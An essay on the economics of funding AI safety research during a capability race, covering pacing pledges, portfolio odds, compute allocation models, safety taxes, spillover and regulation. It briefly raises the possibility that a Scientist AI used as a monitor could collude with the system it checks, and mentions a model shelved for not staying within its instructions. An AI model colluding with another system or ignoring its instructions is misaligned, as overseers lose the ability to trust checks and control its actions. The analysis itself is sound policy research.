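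Anthropic has adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomed Amodei's essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project but called it far too weak. The disagreement is mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland expects alignment to take many years, longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore argues that a domestic slowdown can't be enough, and that companies should pause as soon as possible while governments seek a deal. Even the extra year or two that Amodei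 described would be nine to seventeen times as long as the delay Anthropic announced.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a system may surpass human intelligence.

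Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures over time, which companies rarely share. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement to slow down can hold only if rivals notice cheating soon enough. Publishing these figures could help with that, although each company is still reporting on itself. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone would leave companies free to keep racing in that stage.

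## Does spreading safety funding still help when developers are racing?

A portfolio of safety research reduces the danger only if at least one approach works, it is ready before developers release a dangerous system, and the developers use it. If a funder backs five independent approaches that each have a 10 percent chance of working, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one works. If a working method has a 50 percent chance of being ready in time, and developers adopt half of the methods that are ready, the chance of meeting all three conditions is 0.41 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 10 percent.

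### What another approach adds

Adding approaches raises the chance that something works. What it does to the other two chances depends on whether they are shared:

| Approaches funded | At least one works | Also ready and adopted, if one deadline and one decision apply to all methods | Also ready and adopted, if each method has its own separate chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 12% |
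| 10 | 65% | 16% | 22% |
| 20 | 88% | 22% | 40% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 25% | 100% |

The third column is probably closer to the truth, because every method faces roughly the same release dates and the same few companies decide whether to use it. If that column is right, adding more methods cannot raise the overall chance above 25 percent.

The three chances multiply, so the same proportional rise in any of them helps equally. With five approaches, adding a sixth raises the chance that something works from 41 to 47 percent. Raising the chance of being ready from 50 to 57 percent would help as much, and so would the same proportional rise in the chance of adoption.

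This lets a funder compare another approach with a longer deadline. Suppose that half of all working methods are ready within three years, half of the rest within another three, and so on, and that developers plan to release in three years. If the funder already has five approaches, a sixth is worth as much as an eight-month delay in release. With ten approaches, an eleventh is worth three months, and with twenty, another is worth three weeks. If the five approaches all depend on one assumption that has a 30 percent chance of being true, as in the earlier example, a sixth that depends on the same assumption is worth less than three months.

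A longer deadline is therefore worth more to a funder with a large portfolio, or with approaches that would fail together. Funders can pay for another approach, but developers and governments control the deadline. On the same assumptions, if every company delayed by six weeks, as Anthropic announced it would, the overall chance of success would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points from adding a sixth approach.

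Money can also help a method be ready in time, for example by paying for large-scale tests before anyone is sure the idea works. This spending comes from the same budget as adding approaches, and it is the better choice when a method works in small experiments and a release is close.

### How companies respond to faster safety research

The calculation above assumes a fixed release date. But companies that feel safer may release sooner, which would use up some of the time the research was meant to save.

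In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, faster safety progress makes an agreement to slow down easier to keep, but it doesn't always end the race. Assume the same profit and discount rates as in the earlier example, and a hazard that rises steadily as capabilities move further above the level that safety work can handle. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, racing remains stable as long as the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 for each unit of distance. That cutoff falls to 4 as safety's speed approaches the top speed, so racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as development.

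The cutoff stays above zero because faster safety research has two opposing effects on the incentive to race. It reduces what a firm gains by racing, since an agreement to keep level with safety would let the firm grow almost as fast. But it also makes racing less dangerous, since the firm doesn't get as far ahead of safety. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as capabilities pass the threshold, the cutoff falls to zero, and fast enough safety research would end the race. Nobody knows which description is closer to the real danger.

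Fudenberg and Koh also treat safety progress as given and equally available to both firms. A method that only one firm uses, or that neither uses, would not count as progress in their model.

Gan's model of three companies shows how much a race might reduce the benefit of spreading safety funding. The table uses the scenario in which racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The 46 percent comes from applying Gan's formulas, and the other figures are Gan's own.

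| Case | Risk if companies don't speed up | Risk when they do | Share of computing power they put into capability research | Risk under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of computing power on safety | 75% | 75% | 50% | 5.8% |
| 25% on safety at every company | 46% | 53.6% | 75% | 4.1% |
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 63% | 66.1% | 61% | 4.9% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 31.6% | 44.0% | 95% | 3.5% |

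In the model, extra safety research lowers the risk in every case, even though companies cancel between a quarter and a third of the gain by racing faster. A shared rule lowers the risk far more, and once there is one, extra safety research lowers it by only another point or two.

The 4.1 percent isn't a fair benchmark for a funder, though, because governments seem unlikely to hold companies to such a slow pace for years. Devoting 25 percent of computing power to safety gets about three quarters of the way to the 47 percent risk under a rule that allows at most a year's delay, but it would also require every company to take part.

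The 53.6 percent figure may be too high within Gan's own scenario. With 25 percent on safety, the companies put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave nothing for customers. They can do this because the model gives them no revenue before the takeoff ends. A real company has to earn money in the meantime and would probably speed up less.

### Where the computing power would come from

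Philanthropists couldn't pay for a shift of this size. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, moving 10 percent to safety would cost more than $2 billion a year at one company. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projected that all its funders together would give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The companies would have to take most of the computing power from their other work.

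*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) asks which use of computing power should be cut. It considers a single company that starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. No new capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

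A company can take computing power for safety work from customers without delaying new capabilities. Taking it from capability research delays each new capability, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for it. At the allocation Gan examined, safety work cut the hazard by 25 percent more when the computing power came from capability research than when it came from customers. But the company also stays longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models.

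Where the computing power should come from depends on how much of the total customers could use at the end of the takeoff, when capability research no longer needs its half. If they could use more than 63.5 percent, finishing on time is valuable to them, and they lose less by giving up some computing power now than by a delay. If they could use less, some of the computing power should also come from capability research.

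That threshold depends heavily on capability research's initial share of computing power. If that share is above 64 percent, capability research is the better source of computing power for extra safety work, however much customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73 percent of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. By that measure, Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent also covers free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

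In Gan's scenario, raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking it from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Under that plan, safety's share starts at more than a third and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point. Early safety knowledge protects against all the later danger, and customers lose little at that stage because there is less computing power and the models are weaker. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

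These gains come from a model without rival developers who could respond, so they would probably be smaller in a race. They also depend on the assumption that safety research is quite productive. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and no experiment supports that figure.

Extra computing power for safety helps little when most safety learning doesn't depend on it, for instance because the learning comes from studying models already in use. Gan assumes that half of the learning is of this kind, so doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about 21 percent. If nine tenths were of this kind, the same doubling would speed it up by only 4 percent. Slowing capability research would then be the better choice, since it gives all the learning more time.

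The other is when safety research is unproductive however much computing power it has. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would by itself add to the danger, because the company would spend more months at each dangerous level and learn too little. Extra time helps only if somebody is doing safety research that can use it, which is a good argument for funding several approaches even for people who think slowing down matters most.

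### Who would use an expensive method?

The payoffs in Gan's race model also give the smallest reduction in danger for which a self-interested company would accept a safety tax, meaning the delay caused by using a safer method. This calculation assumes that three equally placed companies are racing, each with a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and that the method delays a company by a certain number of months and removes a fixed share of the danger from its own systems.

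| Delay caused by the method | Chance of winning if one company adopts it alone | Danger it must remove for one company to adopt it alone | Danger it must remove if all three adopt it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 17% | 68% | 2.2% |
| 24 months | 8% | More than all of it | 4.3% |

In this scenario, a racing company would accept a moderate safety tax, because a catastrophe would destroy the company too. It would refuse a method that delayed it by two years, even if the method made its own systems perfectly safe. If all three companies use the method, their chances of winning don't change, so a much smaller benefit is enough to justify using it.

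If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the figures for a company acting alone barely change, because Gan then also assumes a weaker contest. The last column rises almost fivefold, to about 10 percent for a 12-month delay, because there is less danger to remove. The table also assumes that each company knows how much danger the method removes. A company that doubts the danger, or the tests showing that the method works, will refuse methods that it should accept according to the table.

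In Dung and Mai's comparison, the methods with the fewest shared failures, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, also have the highest safety tax. A funder who chooses approaches only because they fail in different cases may end up funding a method that no racing company will use.

Suppose companies would adopt a working cheap method 80 percent of the time and a working expensive one 30 percent of the time. Five cheap approaches that share one assumption have a 26 percent chance of producing a working method and a 21 percent chance of producing one that companies also adopt. Five independent but expensive approaches have a 41 percent chance of producing a working method, but a 12 percent chance of producing one that companies also adopt. The independent approaches would be better only if companies adopted their working methods at least 51 percent of the time.

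That is a reason not to move the whole portfolio to expensive methods, but funding a few still makes sense. A sixth cheap approach that shares the assumption would add about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of producing a method that companies use. One unrelated, expensive approach would add about 2.2 points, because it can succeed when all the cheap ones fail.

Further research can also lower the safety tax. Dung and Mai think iterated amplification may need a redesign, because people have to break up every task, and some tasks may be too complex for them to break up. They see Scientist AI as more tractable, since it needs no human labelling and its performance has no obvious ceiling. Companies could also keep an ordinary system and use a Scientist AI to check its actions. The safety tax should then be much lower, although Dung and Mai are unsure whether the two systems could collude.

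### Methods that pay for themselves

One counterargument is that developers adopt useful alignment methods because they are profitable. There is good evidence for this. Human feedback began as alignment research, and companies now use it routinely because it improves their products. A method that kept GPT-6.1 Astra within its instructions might have let OpenAI sell the model in October instead of shelving it.

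The argument is much weaker for dangers that customers can't see. A method that stopped a system from turning dangerous later wouldn't visibly change the product, so a company would adopt it only out of concern for rare disasters or because a law required it.

Even where the reply is right, outside funding may not be useful. If companies will pay for a method because it improves their products, philanthropic money spent on it mostly speeds up work that would have happened anyway. The better targets are methods that aren't yet profitable but could be after a few years of work, or that would be cheap enough for a regulator to require.

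### Safety research that also speeds up AI

Some safety research improves AI systems in general, which makes products better, so funding it may speed up the race and bring forward the release that the research was meant to prepare for.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, analysed this problem as part of a proposal to fund alignment research through fees on deals between competing companies. Companies that wanted to share computing power, data or design findings would go through a voluntary broker. For each deal, the broker would charge a Pigouvian tax, a fee equal to the extra expected harm from the resulting speed-up, and spend the money on alignment research. The proposal builds on Tan's model. As safety research improves, the range in which companies deploy at an expected loss shrinks and eventually disappears.

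Kapelko assumes that a share of the funded research adds to capabilities instead of safety. In the simpler version of the model, enough funding makes safety research win the race against the leading company if that share is below a critical level. Above that level, no amount of funding is enough, and the only remedy is to fund different research.

A stricter version, which counts how safety knowledge builds up over time, gives a less comfortable result. More funding brings forward the date when safety research is ready, but with diminishing returns, so that four times the money halves the wait. The capability spillover grows in direct proportion to the money. An example with invented numbers follows the same equations:

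| Units of funding | Safety research ready after | Dangerous system arrives, no spillover | Dangerous system arrives, some spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 years | 6.0 years | 5.5 years |
| 4 | 4.0 years | 6.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 9 | 2.7 years | 6.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 16 | 2.0 years | 6.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 64 | 1.0 years | 6.0 years | 0.8 years |

Without spillover, more money always helps. With spillover, safety research is ready first at 4, 9 or 16 units of funding, but the dangerous system arrives first at 64. The spillover in the example is modest at first, with each unit of funding adding a tenth to the original speed of progress toward the dangerous system. Safety funding today is tiny next to what companies spend on capabilities, so the 64-unit case is probably not a present concern. The result matters more for a future in which AI systems do much of the safety research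 and funding grows quickly.

To keep spillover low, Kapelko would have the broker fund only projects whose measured correlation with general capabilities is below a limit. The measure comes from a 2024 study, *Safetywashing*, in which Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of language models on safety tests and on tests of general ability. On many safety tests, the more capable models scored higher. Companies could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

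That study is useful history, but it doesn't provide the filter that the proposal needs because it measured tests rather than research projects. If a safety score rises with general ability, the problem may shrink without special funding, which is a reason to spend the money elsewhere. The correlation doesn't show that research on the problem makes AI more capable. Kapelko acknowledges that nobody has an agreed way to separate safety research from capability research in areas such as interpretability, and that some spillover will remain.

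Kapelko argues that, with poor measurement, the broker would at worst fund the same mix of research that philanthropists fund now. But the broker would also arrange deals that speed up the companies, which philanthropists don't do. If the research it funded turned out to be worthless, the result would be worse than having no broker.

In Gan's allocation model, safety work that also advances capabilities (spillover) causes less delay and less loss to customers, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could ask for more safety work. Gan compared 13 versions of how safety research might work. Without spillover, choosing a fixed rule in advance added at most about 0.3 points of risk, even if the regulator had misjudged how productive the research would be. With spillover, it added up to 5.9 points under the main limit on lost services. If this is right, measuring how much safety research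 speeds up AI is more urgent than forecasting how well each line of research will do.

### Paying for the method or requiring it

Governments could deal with the safety tax by running their own programmes, subsidising companies or requiring every company to pay it. Dung and Mai favour public programmes for the expensive methods, since a public programme can work on Scientist AI for ten years without losing customers. Public programmes raise the chance of finding a method that works, but don't get companies to use it. For that, a programme would have to build systems as capable as the companies' own or make a method cheap enough for them to add. The scale is daunting, as Anthropic spent about 150 times as much on computing and infrastructure in one quarter as the British government's Alignment Project has raised in total.

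Subsidies work best when safety work requires extra money rather than a delay. A government can pay for computing power, engineers or outside tests, which gives a company less reason to skip the work. Compensating a company for a delay can be far more expensive. In Gan's race scenario, a company that delays by three months while its rivals carry on loses about 8 percent of its expected value, and one that delays by a year loses about 27 percent, before counting any benefit from lower danger. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $80 billion and $270 billion. A subsidy may also free the company's own money for capability research, unless the government can check what the company would have spent on safety without it.

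A binding requirement makes it much easier to justify delaying development for safety, as the last column of the adoption table shows. With a requirement in place, a method that removes 2.2 percent of the danger is worth a year's delay, while in the lower-risk scenario it must remove about 10 percent. The requirement has to cover all the serious competitors, and a national law leaves out foreign ones.

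It also has to require something that an inspector can check. A minimum share of computing power for safety would be hard to check at Anthropic, which plans its computing as a single pool and relied on rough labels for one week to estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety. The White House accord doesn't set a share, and Gan points out that turning it into law would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

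A law could instead limit risk and let companies choose how to meet the limit. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. These figures are the forecasters' judgement, and the reduction depends on assessors who can tell a safe method from one that only appears safe. A cap would reward whichever method reduced risk at the lowest cost, so it wouldn't commit companies to the method the government preferred. A rule that named a method would have to wait until researchers were fairly sure which one worked.

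Requirements and funding make each other more valuable. In the example at the start of this section, if a law raised the chance of adoption from 50 to 90 percent, the overall chance would rise from 10 to 18 percent, and a sixth approach would add 2.7 points instead of 1.5. If companies adopted only one working method in ten, the sixth approach would add 0.3 points. A funder who expects adoption that low would do better to spend the next grant on making an existing method cheaper to use.
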